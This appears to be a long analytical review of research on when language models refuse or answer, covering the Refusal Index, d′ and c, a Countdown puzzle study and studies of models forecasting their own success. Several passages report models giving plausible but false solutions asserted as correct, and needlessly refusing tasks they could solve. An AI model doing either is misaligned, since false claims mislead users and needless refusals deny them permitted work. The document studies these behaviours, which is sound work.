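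The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so lower is better. The F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are correct, and the weighted score subtracts a penalty for every attempt.

The Refusal Index varied much less across prompts than its rivals, as a measure of discrimination should. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, where the variation was 0.23. Pan and colleagues report an average difference of only 0.07, relative to the mean, between the most and least cautious prompts, but positive and negative changes partly cancel in that average. The average absolute difference is 0.18, still well below the F-score's 0.54.

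The index, however, ranked the models less consistently than any of its rivals, with a W of 0.47. Pan and colleagues reply that the other scores are consistent mostly because accuracy and refusal rates are, and the F-score's fall from 0.90 to 0.10 after adjustment supports them. The index is the most consistent when they remove both influences, but not when they remove only one. Each adjustment fits flexible curves to eight points per model, so small differences between the adjusted values mean little. Some of the inconsistency may also be real. Among the five models tested with added context, the index averaged 0.56 with misleading context and 0.24 with contradictory context.

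Pan and colleagues also compared the index with the AUROC of refusal probabilities estimated from 100 responses per question. The correlation across models was 85%, higher than for any other score. The index therefore ranks models similarly with a small fraction of the computation.

The index was only weakly related to accuracy on SimpleQA, which accounted for about 24% of the differences in it. Model family seemed to matter more, with the two Claude models highest at 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowest at 0.12. Most of the intervals are wide, such as 0.41 to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.19 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1, so many of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. Gemma-3-12B's value, 0.25, lies outside its own interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.

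### What the two-pass estimate measures

The Refusal Index is defined using probabilities but estimated from one refusal decision and one graded answer per question, and the estimate can differ greatly from the defined value. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It refuses the easier half 10% of the time and the harder half 30% of the time. Because it is always more likely to refuse the harder questions, its index under the definition is 1.

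Out of every hundred questions, the model would on average answer 44 correctly and 36 incorrectly in the first pass, and refuse 20. In the second pass, it would on average answer 6 of those 20 correctly and 14 incorrectly. The copula converts these counts into an index of 0.34. The calculation assumes that a fixed threshold on the question determines every refusal, but the model refuses the same question on one run and answers it on the next. This random variation lowers the estimate, even when the ordering is perfect.

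Published values of the index run from 0.12 to 0.52. A low value may mean that a model cannot tell which questions it will fail, or that it can tell but refuses them inconsistently. Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.34 on SimpleQA, but its refusal probabilities had an AUROC above 0.91 on a mixed set of factual questions. The different questions and inconsistent refusals may each explain part of this contrast.

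The estimate also depends a little on the question mix. If the model with 60% refusal recall and 5% capability loss always solved its solvable questions and never solved the others, its index would be 0.81 with 30% of questions solvable, 0.84 with 70% and 0.76 with 95%. The index changes much less than C/B, which falls from 18.7 to 0.42 over the same range.

Pan and colleagues compare the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and find that it fits best on average. This is weak evidence for the Gaussian copula, because once the refusal rate and the error rate are fixed, a table of four counts leaves only one number to fit. The Gaussian copula can match that number exactly, and in many cases so can the alternatives.

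### Good ordering and too many answers

Measures of discrimination, such as the Refusal Index, don't show how often a model refuses. On SimpleQA, GLM-4.5 and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same index, 0.30 and 0.28. GLM-4.5 refused 79% of the questions and answered 15% wrongly, while GPT-4.1 refused 6% and answered 60% wrongly. Someone who compared the two models by the index alone would miss most of the difference that users notice.

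A model can also order questions correctly by difficulty and still be over-confident. If it could solve only half the questions on a test and refused only the hardest 1%, it would rank that 1% correctly against the rest but be over-confident on 49 in every hundred questions. Pan and colleagues sometimes overlook this, as when they take Qwen3-32B's moderate index as a sign of over-confidence. A rank correlation cannot show over-confidence, because a model that refused far too much could have the same correlation.

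Gondil's study of models predicting their own safety refusals shows how much bias can reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2 (d′ of 3.29 against 2.40), but it leaned strongly towards predicting a refusal (c of −0.86), so its predictions were less accurate than GPT-5.2's when partial refusals counted as refusals. A model like Llama mainly needs a different threshold, which is usually easier to change than its ability to tell questions apart.

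### Including the costs

A c of 0 means that the two error rates are equal. It does not mean that the threshold is in the best place, which depends on the question mix and on how much harm each kind of error does. If an over-conservative refusal costs k_B and an over-confident answer costs k_C, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

best c = ln[ s/(1 − s) × k_B/k_C ] / d′

With equal costs and a d′ of 1.90, this gives the following results for the example model, whose actual c is 0.70:

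| Solvable questions | Best c | Errors per 100 at the best c | Errors per 100 at c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.45 | 14.9 | 29.5 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 95% | 1.55 | 4.2 | 6.75 |

When 30% of the questions are solvable, the model refuses far too little. When 95% are solvable, it refuses too much, even though its c is positive. It would do better never to refuse in that case, because its only errors would be on the five unsolvable questions. The question mix should not affect a measure of discrimination, but anyone deciding how cautious a model should be has to take it into account.

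Models may adjust poorly when told how common each kind of case is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and told them the share of each. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Most models that had been through it shifted their answers more than the stated shares justified, while most raw models shifted theirs too little.

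Which of two models is better can depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one model refuses 60% of unsolvable questions and 5% of solvable ones, as in the example, and another has the same d′ but no bias, so it refuses 83% and 17%. If 70% of questions are solvable, the first model makes 12 over-confident and 3.5 over-conservative errors per hundred questions, and the second makes about 5 and 12. The first model is slightly better if both kinds of error are equally bad, but the second is better if an over-confident answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless refusal.

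The weights should also reflect how wrong each decision was. With the +1, 0 and −1 scoring used earlier, answering a question with a solve rate p below 0.5 loses 1 − 2p points on average, and refusing one above 0.5 loses 2p − 1. If r is the probability of refusing each question, the losses are

over-confidence loss = average of (1 − r) · max(0, 1 − 2p)

over-conservatism loss = average of r · max(0, 2p − 1)

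where both averages cover all the questions. Take the model with 12 over-confident answers and 3.5 over-conservative refusals per hundred. If the answers were to questions with a solve rate of 0.05 and the refusals to questions with a solve rate of 0.6, the losses per hundred questions would be 10.8 and 0.7 points, a ratio of about 15. If the solve rates were 0.4 and 0.95 instead, the losses would be 2.4 and 3.15, and over-conservatism would be the larger problem. The count C/B is 3.4 in both cases.

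Estimated solve rates inflate these losses slightly. At a true solve rate of 0.5, answering and refusing are equally good, but with eight sampled answers either decision appears to lose 0.14 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by using one batch of answers to identify the type of error and a separate batch to estimate the loss.

A single weighted score is useful only if its weights are clear. Pan and colleagues' score is accuracy minus a fixed penalty for every attempt, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the penalty. They give the penalty as 0.2, which would favour answering any question with a better than one-in-five chance of success, but their published SimpleQA scores match a penalty of 1. GPT-4.1, with 34% right and 6% refused, scores −0.60, whereas a penalty of 0.2 would give it +0.15. With a penalty of 1, even a correct answer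 adds nothing to the score, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks first after refusing 93% of the questions.

### Which figures to report

No single number answers both how well a model picks the questions to refuse and whether it refuses too many. A usable report would give refusal recall and capability loss with the number of questions behind each, d′ and c, and the two losses under a stated scoring rule. The example model might look like this on a test with 300 unsolvable and 700 solvable questions:

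| Figure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal recall | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| Capability loss | 5% | 3.6% to 6.9% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.69 to 2.11 |
| c | 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| C/B, at this mix only | 3.4 | 2.4 to 4.9 |

With 30 unsolvable and 70 solvable questions, the interval for d′ would widen to between 1.2 and 2.6, too wide to separate most of the models in *AgentAbstain*, whose values run from 0.99 to 2.06. When researchers can run only two passes, the Refusal Index is a reasonable substitute for d′, but they should report it with the refusal rate and the accuracy under forced answering. The index needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be similarly stable.

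Researchers can compute confidence intervals for all these figures with a bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement until they have a new test of the original size, recompute every figure, and repeat this a thousand times or more. They should draw whole questions rather than single responses, because responses to the same question are not independent. If they also redrew the sampled answers used to assign each label, the intervals would include the uncertainty in the labels. This would not correct the false asymmetry that ties create when the number of answers is even, because the labelling rule would cause the same error in every draw.

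## The Countdown experiment: six times more over-confidence than over-conservatism

The sixfold difference between over-confidence and over-conservatism comes from one model, Qwen3-32B, on Countdown puzzles. Guan and colleagues published the result in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a collection of computational linguistics conference papers. Before proposing a training method, they tested how existing models behave as the puzzles grow from three numbers to eight.

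### The puzzles

Countdown is popular with researchers partly because its answers are easy to check. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* proposes it as a test of planning because many existing tests use loosely defined tasks, such as arranging a trip, that are hard to verify. The search also grows quickly as numbers are added. According to *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses six-number Countdown, the upper bound on the number of states a solver might have to consider is over 5,400 times larger for six numbers than for the four in Game24. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the list gets longer.

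The count of numbers is still only a rough guide to difficulty. In the puzzle with the target 17, 74 appears twice, so a solver can subtract one from the other to get 0, then multiply any numbers it does not need by 0 to cancel them. A puzzle with eight different numbers has no such easy shortcut.

Guan and colleagues generated the puzzles for their training experiments with Reasoning Gym, and they may have done the same for the diagnostic study. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes this library of more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic checkers. Its Countdown generator stores a solution with each puzzle, so every puzzle should be solvable, and "unsolvable" then means only that the model can't solve it. Some stored solutions have been wrong. In *Fix(reasoning_gym/games/countdown): Resolve SymPy parsing conflict for 10+ input numbers*, the developer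 asaberui1 (2025) showed an 11-number puzzle with the target 269 whose stored solution came to 496. That bug does not affect puzzles of up to eight numbers.

It is unclear whether a solution must use every number. In their appendix, Guan and colleagues let the solver use each number at most once, but the models in their examples try to use each number exactly once. Under the at-most-once rule, a grader would accept solutions that leave numbers out, so more puzzles would count as solvable.

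They drew eight responses per puzzle, as in all their evaluations. They do not give the number of puzzles per level in the diagnostic study, but they used 100 per level in the later training experiments.

### Refusals with and without encouragement

The five models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B from Alibaba, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each was tested with two prompts. The baseline prompt just asked for a solution, and the other encouraged the model to admit when it could not solve a puzzle.

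Under the baseline prompt, only DeepSeek-V3.2 refused, and it did so less than 1% of the time. Errors rose steeply with difficulty, and Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. When encouraged to refuse, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. Guan and colleagues report that, on the hardest puzzles, over 80% of the attempts that were bound to fail still happened despite the encouragement.

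The baseline result is weak evidence about whether models know their limits, because a model asked for an expression may take the request as an instruction to produce one. The lack of refusals from gpt-oss-120b under the second prompt is stronger evidence, but the model might still have had a good idea of which puzzles it would fail.

A later table in the paper conflicts with the near-zero baseline. It shows the untrained Qwen3-8B refusing 13.92% of Countdown puzzles and the untrained Qwen3-14B refusing 7.88%. The first figure does not look like a misprint, because it is consistent with the other columns. With an accuracy of 59.67%, it leaves 26.41% wrong answers, which make up 65.5% of the model's failures, the share the table gives. The figures for Qwen3-14B are also consistent with each other.

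The most likely explanation is a different prompt. Judging by its scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the untrained Qwen3-8B never refused on either. It does not seem to refuse unless the prompt mentions it, so the Countdown table probably comes from a prompt that did.

### Three kinds of failed attempt

Between 57% and 68% of failures, depending on the difficulty, ended in a plausible but false solution, like the expression for 17 that used the 6 twice. Guan and colleagues call this specious reasoning. Another 30% to 40% were endless generation, in which the model keeps trying combinations even though it is making no progress. Their example is the attempt to make 168 that ran into the 32,000-token limit. The rest were degenerate repetition, in which the model repeats the same steps, and their share fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles became harder.

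In the paper's example of repetition, the numbers are 37, 97, 3, 51, 3, 66, 38 and 3, and the target is 275. The model began sensibly by adding all eight numbers to get 298 and noting that this was 23 too many. After more than 50 failed attempts, it answered (97 + 66 + 51 + 38 + 37) − (3 + 3 + 3) and asserted that this equals 275, but it equals 280. The puzzle has a solution, which is 97 × 3 + 37 + 51 − 66 − 38 + 3 − 3.

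This attempt would also count as specious reasoning, because it ends with a false claim. Guan and colleagues do not explain how they sorted such cases, so the boundaries between the patterns are uncertain. They also do not say which models the percentages cover.

The paper concludes that models pushed beyond their ability fabricate increasingly sophisticated justifications to appear correct. The percentages support a more modest claim, that false solutions make up a somewhat larger share of failures on harder puzzles. Using a number twice is an ordinary slip, and it is easier to make with eight numbers to track. The 13% for repetition may also rest on very few cases, because models seldom fail the easiest puzzles.

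### The four outcomes for Qwen3-32B

Over-confident answers made up 20% of Qwen3-32B's outcomes and over-conservative refusals 3.4%, a ratio of 5.9.

Guan and colleagues attribute these figures to "standard prompting" in the introduction and use the term "naive prompting" in a caption. Neither term can mean the baseline prompt, because Qwen3-32B never refused under it, so over-conservatism and refusal recall would both be exactly zero. The figures must come from a prompt that encouraged refusal, which means the ratio describes Qwen3-32B after it had been prompted to be somewhat cautious.

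Refusal recall fell from 100% on the easiest puzzles to about 30% on the hardest, while capability loss rose from 0% to about 10%. In the introduction, Guan and colleagues instead attribute the 10% loss to "easy" tasks. They probably mean tasks the model can solve, since that fits both their main text and the graph's caption. The difference matters because a model that refused a tenth of all three-number puzzles would have a much stranger problem than one that gave up on some difficult puzzles it could have solved.

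The 100% refusal recall at the easiest level may be based on very few failures. If Qwen3-32B failed only two of the three-number puzzles and refused both, the 95% Wilson interval would extend down to 34%. Part of the apparent collapse could therefore be due to chance.

At the hardest level, a refusal recall of 0.3 and a capability loss of 0.1 give

d′ = z(0.3) − z(0.1) = −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76

c = −½ · (−0.52 − 1.28) = 0.90

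Qwen3-32B's refusals are only weakly related to what it can solve, and it is strongly biased towards answering. Both estimates are rough. With 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles and one response to each, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 0.2 to 1.4.

More caution alone would not help much. If the model moved its threshold until c was 0, it would refuse 65% of the unsolvable puzzles but also 35% of the solvable ones. With equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable puzzles, its errors would fall only from 40 to 35 per hundred puzzles. If two thirds of the hardest puzzles were solvable and both kinds of error were equally bad, the present threshold would be about right.

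As difficulty increases, refusal recall falls and capability loss rises, so models get worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Guan and colleagues instead interpret the trend as a "uniform shift" in behaviour that protects too little on hard tasks and does harm on solvable ones. But if a model became uniformly more cautious, both measures would rise.

### How much of the ratio comes from the question mix

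The ratio of 5.9 compares counts, so it depends on how many of the puzzles Qwen3-32B can solve. The other results limit that number. If refusal recall is at least 30% at every level, the model answers at most 70% of the puzzles it can't solve. These over-confident answers make up 20% of all puzzles, so at least 29% of the puzzles must be unsolvable for the model (20/0.7). If capability loss is at most 10%, the model refuses at most 10% of the puzzles it can solve. These over-conservative refusals make up 3.4% of all puzzles, so at least 34% must be solvable (3.4/0.1). The unsolvable share is therefore between 29% and 66%. The table shows what the same two counts would mean at different points in this range.

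| Unsolvable puzzles | Refusal recall | Capability loss | Ratio of the two error rates | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 4.9% | 13.7 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 50% | 5.7% | 8.8 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 60% | 6.8% | 5.9 | 1.74 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 67% | 8.5% | 3.9 | 1.80 | 0.47 |

The true share is probably near the top of the table, because the smaller Qwen3-8B solves about 60% of puzzles with four, six and eight numbers, and Qwen3-32B should do at least as well. If so, the question mix makes the asymmetry look smaller than it is, and the model answers an unsolvable puzzle roughly 9 to 14 times as often as it refuses a solvable one.

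Every d′ in the table is higher than the 0.76 at the hardest level. Pooling the levels could explain much of the difference, because it is easier to tell that eight numbers are harder to combine than three than to tell apart two puzzles of the same size.

### How much comes from the labels

The labelling rule counts ties as unsolvable, which inflates over-confidence. If solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, one puzzle in nine would be a tie. Treating half of these as solvable would shift as much as 5.6 percentage points of answers from over-confident to ideal, and the ratio would fall from 5.9 to 4.2.

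Noisy labels also reduce d′, especially on hard puzzles with solve rates near the threshold. In the earlier example of a perfect model with solve rates of 0.4 and 0.6, labels from eight responses would give a d′ of only about 1.2. Qwen3-32B's d′ of 0.76 may therefore understate how well it distinguishes the hardest puzzles.

Unfinished attempts also inflate over-confidence if Guan and colleagues count them as answers. Endless generation made up 30% to 40% of failures. If the same share of Qwen3-32B's over-confident responses ended at the token limit, removing them would reduce over-confidence from 20% to between 12% and 14%, and the ratio of over-confidence to over-conservatism to between 3.5 and 4.1. Correcting for both ties and unfinished attempts would reduce the ratio to between about 2.5 and 3.

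The circularity described earlier is a more serious uncertainty. Guan and colleagues do not say whether Qwen3-32B could refuse while they measured its solve rates. If it could, some refusals that look ideal were over-conservative.

Readers cannot tell from the published rates whether the same eight responses supplied both the label and the refusals. If they did, a solvable puzzle would have at most three refusals, so capability loss could not exceed 37.5%. The reported values are far below that limit, so they would be possible either way.

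The effect on the ratio could be large. With 35% of puzzles unsolvable, ideal refusals would make up 15% of outcomes. If a third of these were actually refusals of puzzles the model could solve, over-conservatism would rise from 3.4% to 8.4%, and the ratio would fall to 2.4 even with no change in over-confidence. Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer the puzzles it refused would show how many of them it could solve.

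These three problems with the labels exaggerate over-confidence relative to over-conservatism, while the question mix probably has the opposite effect. The direction of the asymmetry is more certain than its size. All five models kept answering as their error rates rose, which fits that direction, but "six times" is too precise for what the study measured.

The exact prompts and the counts for each puzzle would resolve most of this, but the paper includes neither, although Guan and colleagues give the address of a GitHub repository for their code. Their page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, has no linked models or datasets.

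### The cost in tokens

When Guan and colleagues compared response lengths across the four outcomes, over-confident attempts were two to three times as long as warranted refusals. Refusals of both kinds clustered around a typical length, while over-confident attempts had a tail of very long responses. The token limit cuts this tail short, so the gap might be wider without the limit.

They take the gap as a sign that a model could save computation by refusing. But difficulty may explain much of it, because refusal recall was highest on the small puzzles, which need less reasoning whatever the outcome. One version of Qwen3-8B from their training experiments averaged 2,240 tokens on four-number puzzles and 7,042 on eight-number ones, also a threefold difference. It would be fairer to compare refusals with over-confident answers to puzzles of the same size.

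The computation saved also depends on when the model refuses. If it refuses after searching for 10,000 tokens, it spares the user a false solution but uses nearly as much computation as a wrong answer would have taken.

### Beyond one model and one puzzle

The four outcomes are reported only for Qwen3-32B. The other models in the study responded so differently to encouragement that their ratios must also differ. For gpt-oss-120b, which never refused, over-conservatism would be zero and the ratio infinite. All five models date from 2025, and stronger models would find many of these puzzles easy.

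Guan and colleagues also used Sudoku in their training experiments, but did not label the puzzles by solve rate. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved 46.88% of them, and 89.41% of its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 50.75% and 80.46%. (The table lists refusal rates of 10.62% and 18.62%, but the other columns imply 5.62% and 9.62%.) Both models therefore tended to answer rather than refuse on Sudoku too, but these figures do not show how many of the refused puzzles they could have solved.

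Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), who study how models can learn to assess their own ability, also start from the view that models overestimate their competence and attempt problems they cannot solve. Countdown and Sudoku are puzzles with fixed rules, so a model can check any candidate solution, and one that answers wrongly has missed an error it could have found. The balance between over-confidence and over-conservatism could be quite different on tasks where a model has no comparable way to check its answers.

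## Stated forecasts and internal signals: why models answer what they cannot solve

Whether a model refuses depends on its estimate of how likely it is to be right and on its rule for how high that estimate must be before it answers. For example, two models might each have a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. The first estimates its chance at 70% and the second at 20%, but both answer. Both answers count as over-confident in the table of four outcomes, though the first results from a wrong estimate and the second from a wrong decision rule. Experience of failure might correct the first model's estimate, while a clearer instruction might be enough to raise the second model's threshold for answering.

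A model may answer a question it cannot solve because its estimate of its chance of success is too high or because its threshold for answering is too low. Both causes lead to the same behaviour, so researchers cannot separate them by counting answers and refusals. They also have to ask the model to forecast its chance of success.

### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments of this kind for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its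 forecast.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, even though the prompt warned that failing after a positive prediction would be a very serious mistake. Most models tended to give higher forecasts to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (AUROC above 0.5). In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models did not make better forecasts. In the Claude family, as general ability rose, over-confidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to improve, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the other models.

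With only one attempt per task, even forecasts that exactly matched the model's solve rates would have an AUROC below 1, because the model would fail some tasks it usually solves. This noise does not affect the finding of over-confidence, since lucky and unlucky attempts cancel out over 1,140 tasks.

### Contracts that can lose money

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who could accept or decline programming tasks. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model received nine offers in a row and gave a forecast and a decision for each. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

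Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine tasks, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The researchers used each pattern once, so half the offers were solvable. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced some tasks to keep the same balance. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, and one that chose perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

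If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, then

average profit = ½ · (a − b) = ½ · (refusal recall − capability loss)

This difference reflects both bias and discrimination. With a d′ of 1, a model that declines only 2% of solvable tasks would earn about 6 cents per offer, while an unbiased one would earn about 19 cents.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned most from failure, mainly by declining more often. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached the ideal acceptance rate of 50% by the fifth offer and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before, and its profit stayed close to zero. Larger models generally learned better, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. Even after nine offers, every model's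 average forecast was above 50%.

The setup encouraged caution in two ways. The instructions described an earlier failure on an accepted contract as a sign of over-confidence and a reason to be more selective. Models also got no feedback on whether they would have succeeded at the contracts they declined, so the feedback could show that they had accepted too many offers but not that they had declined too many. With more offers, the same feedback might have made some models too cautious.

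The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. All the models had solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, so a model could choose well by judging how hard a task was for models in general. Some of the tasks that every model failed may also have had faulty tests, which no model could have foreseen.

### Were the estimates or the decisions at fault?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on inflated forecasts. To test this, they grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time and looked in each group for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted offers and below which it declined them. For every model, the best thresholds matched nearly all the decisions.

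They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the agent's current profit and u(w) is its value to the agent. An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, losing the next dollar would be four times as bad as gaining one would be good. All the models had thresholds on the cautious side, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion.

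They also report that u(w) always rises with profit, as rational choice requires, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. Rearranging it shows that each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, which is always positive in that range. The support for rationality therefore comes from how consistently the models followed a threshold. A model that accepts nearly everything will easily appear consistent, because any very low threshold will match its decisions. The models also wrote the forecast immediately before the decision, which may have made the two agree more.

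The results are still good evidence against the explanation that these models forecast failure and accept anyway. When a model accepted an impossible contract, it had usually forecast a good chance of success.

They do not clearly separate risk aversion from a correction for inflated forecasts. If a model's forecasts were 25 points too high and it had learned to discount them, the best threshold would be 0.75, and the model would look risk-averse. Sonnet 3.5 fits this description, since its acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did. Its stated estimates remained poor while its decisions became fairly good, so stated forecasts can make a model's judgement look worse than its behaviour does.

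### Forecasts during an attempt

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in real software projects. A technical fault removed one task. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventual success. Four of the ten configurations included hidden reasoning.

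All ten models were over-confident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less over-confident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more over-confident. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. Several of them were much better at telling solved tasks from failed ones when asked to reflect on the finished work. Most of the OpenAI models' forecasts improved during the task, but those of GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort did not.

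Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers. The Sonnet result is the most discouraging for anyone who wants models to try a puzzle and stop when they can't solve it, because a model that grows more confident during a failing attempt has less and less reason to stop.

### Over-confident on hard questions, under-confident on easy ones

Forecasts can also be too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But nearly all of them were under-confident on two of the easier sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension.

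LifeEval is a test built to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and estimates the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so there is no need to sample answers. A guess for an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, while a guess for a newborn is unlikely to be within one.

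For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their actual chance of success was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the chance of success rose by 82. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people since the 1970s.

The averages hide a large difference between types of model. Michael and colleagues measured how much over-confidence rose as questions became harder. The score is about 1 for a model that always states the same confidence and 0 for one whose confidence matches its chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.941, so their confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and were close to calibrated on this test, with mean confidence of 53.5% against actual accuracy of 54.2%.

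In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of three older models with that of people and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to question difficulty. Asking the models for their confidence without also asking for an answer reduced overconfidence and made their confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

An informal test posted on a web forum produced a more extreme case of under-confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself a 15% chance on ten multiplications of 15-digit numbers and got all ten right. But the prompt required it to attempt every problem and get matching results from two methods. With a plain prompt, the model had given up once the numbers reached seven digits, so a low forecast was reasonable for that prompt but far too low for the demanding one. The test had only a few runs per condition and is weak evidence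 about models in general, but it illustrates why a forecast and a solve rate have to refer to the same setup.

### How noise alone can produce the pattern

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noisy estimates, following earlier work on people. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, but correctly identifies which kind a question is only 75% of the time. Its best forecast is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% for a question that looks easy, and 30% for one that looks hard.

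These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the model solves 70% of the questions to which it assigns 70% and 30% of those to which it assigns 30%. On the truly hard questions, its average forecast is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, but it solves only 10%. On the truly easy ones, its average forecast is 60%, but it solves 90%. The model seems over-confident on hard questions and under-confident on easy ones only because the researcher sorted the questions by a difficulty that the model can't fully detect.

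Noise only partly explains the LifeEval results. The questions include everything that determines their difficulty, so a model that did the calculation would have little noise in its estimate, but the chat models seem not to have done it. The models were also somewhat over-confident in general. A straight line through the results for the shortest and longest ranges crosses from over-confidence to under-confidence at a success rate of about 66%, whereas noise alone would put the crossing near the average success rate of about 53%.

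If 80% of the questions in the example were easy instead of half, the best forecast for a question that looks hard would be about 56%, because most questions that look hard would still be easy. With a threshold of 50%, the model should then answer every question. Its refusal recall would be zero, even with calibrated forecasts and a correct decision rule, solely because it is poor at telling easy questions from hard ones. The same weakness may explain much of Qwen3-32B's over-confidence on Countdown puzzles, where more caution alone would have helped little.

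### When models set their own limits

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) let models define what they could do. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 450 tasks it considered feasible for itself and 450 it considered infeasible. Later, the same model received 400 of each kind without the labels and had to either complete each one or declare it infeasible and give a reason.

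The highest agreement between the two judgements was 80%. This figure counts a model's two rejections of the same task as a disagreement if the reasons differed, so agreement on whether to refuse was somewhat higher.

Kale and Nadadur call it overconfidence when a model rejects a task it had earlier called feasible, and conservatism when it completes one it had called infeasible. Their "confidence balance" is

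(overconfidence − conservatism) / larger of the two

The score runs from −1 to 1. Across models, it was 0.90 for tasks near the limits of their expertise or computing ability and −0.35 for tasks with missing or incoherent context. A score of 1 means only that all the errors were of one kind, even if there were few of them. For example, GPT-4o scored 1 on the first type of task, although its two judgements agreed 88% of the time.

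Nobody graded the completed tasks, so the study measures consistency rather than ability. If a model refuses a task it had called feasible, the earlier claim may have been too optimistic, or the refusal may have been too cautious. For example, the balance on ethical tasks is 0.61, which counts as overconfidence, but Kale and Nadadur themselves describe the models' behaviour there as excessive caution.

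The same problem affects a 2026 follow-up, *Mirage of Mastery*. Kale asked four models for science, technology, engineering and medical problems they were sure they could solve. He then changed the terminology, translated the instructions, and altered the numbers by about 15%. Subject experts checked that the new versions were still feasible. The models rejected between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of them. Kale attributes the models' initial confidence to memorised problems. But if the models could have solved the new versions, the rejections are evidence of over-conservatism. Requiring the models to answer the rejected problems would show whether they could solve them.

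### Signals in the reasoning and the hidden states

A model might have information about its chances of solving a problem that affects neither its forecast nor its decision to answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for such information in four open reasoning models working on competition mathematics. They first counted confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". The final answer was wrong every time uncertain phrases were more common, and right between 80% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, when confident phrases were more common.

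In one example, a model writes that it is not entirely sure, then answers 32 because of the time it has already spent. This is closer to a wrong decision rule than to a wrong estimate, since the model answers despite the doubt in its reasoning.

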